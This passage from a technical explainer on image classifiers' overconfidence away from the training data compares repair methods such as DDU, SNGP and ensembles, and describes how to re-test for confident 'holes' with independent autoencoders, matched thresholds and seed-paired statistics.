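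| Infinite features | Confidence tends to $1/K$ far away | Negligible from pixels alone; useful when added to hidden layers | One extra pass per image |
| DUQ and SNGP | Distances preserved only approximately | Mixed results against an ordinary network's entropy | Retraining with a new output layer |
| DDU | Distances preserved only approximately | Good detection on most benchmarks, weak on ImageNet-O; confidence unchanged | Retraining, plus one pass through the training data |

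Only the infinite-feature extension guarantees uniform predictions, and it does so only in the far limit, which no valid image reaches. The bound for the Gaussian last layer applies to valid images but is too loose to rule out holes among them. The changes to training data and architecture affect predictions on valid images, but the evidence for them is experimental.

For inputs with no natural maximum, such as time or a laboratory measurement, the infinite-feature extension is therefore the obvious choice. For image classifiers that can't be retrained, the version with hidden layers gives the best results for the computation it needs. If retraining is possible, a normalised residual network with DDU's density check is a reasonable start, and one can add images of the kind the hole search found to the training data. If there is enough computing power for several networks, an ensemble is still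 the method that others need to outperform.

### Searching again after the repair

A test can mislead if it uses the same kind of image as the repair. With CEDA on CIFAR-10, average confidence was 0.10 on fresh noise but 0.985 after a search near that noise. Likewise, if the same decoder produces both the training images for a repair and the test grid, a map without holes may only show that the network has learned to recognise that decoder's smears.

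The new map should come from an autoencoder trained from different random starting weights, preferably with a different architecture, and should cover both the original and the repaired classifier. A second method, such as gradient ascent on the pixels or an evolutionary search on latent codes, should look for holes the grid misses. This search should take more steps than any used in training. Hein and colleagues, for example, used 40 steps in training and 200 when checking the result.

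Each classifier again needs its own confidence threshold, set so that 95% of held-out digits pass. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the Gaussian last layer would appear to close more holes than it does, because it also lowers confidence on ordinary digits. DDU also needs a density threshold set in the same way, and only points that pass both checks should be counted.

One pair of maps is not enough to show an improvement, because the hole rate may also change when the same classifier is retrained. Suppose someone trains five pairs of classifiers, one ordinary and one repaired, with the same random seed within each pair. The hole rates below are invented.

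| Seed | Before | After | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 9% | 15 |
| 2 | 31% | 14% | 17 |
| 3 | 27% | 8% | 19 |
| 4 | 22% | 17% | 5 |
| 5 | 29% | 10% | 19 |

The average reduction is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22. The repair very probably helps, although it did little for the fourth seed. Treating the 2,000 far points of one grid as independent observations would make the interval much too narrow.

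Searches from independent random starting points are easier to analyse. If 90 of 100 searches found a hole before the repair and 12 of 100 do afterwards, the 95% intervals are about 83% to 94% and 7% to 20%. People who don't know the predictions still need to look at the images, since the repaired network could be confident about the remaining 12 because they really are digits.

The repair must also leave ordinary predictions intact, which can be checked by comparing accuracy, average confidence and calibration before and after it on test images not used for tuning. In the MNIST experiments of Tang and colleagues, error rose from 0.67% to 1.00%. That is 33 more mistakes among 10,000 digits, more than chance in the choice of test digits would easily explain. Unusual but legitimate digits, such as slanted or very thick ones, should be checked separately, because a repair can make the network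 unsure about them, and so reject some people's handwriting, while barely changing the averages.

Training the network further on the smears that a search found, with a target of $1/K$ for every class, may fix those smears and their close neighbours but leave other holes untouched. One can test for this by patching the holes found with one autoencoder and measuring the hole rate with another. If the rate falls from 25% to 2% on the first autoencoder's map but only to 22% on the second's, the network has learned to be unsure about those particular smears but not about smears in general. More patches from the same decoder are then unlikely to help, and the training images should come from several decoders and from searches in pixel space.
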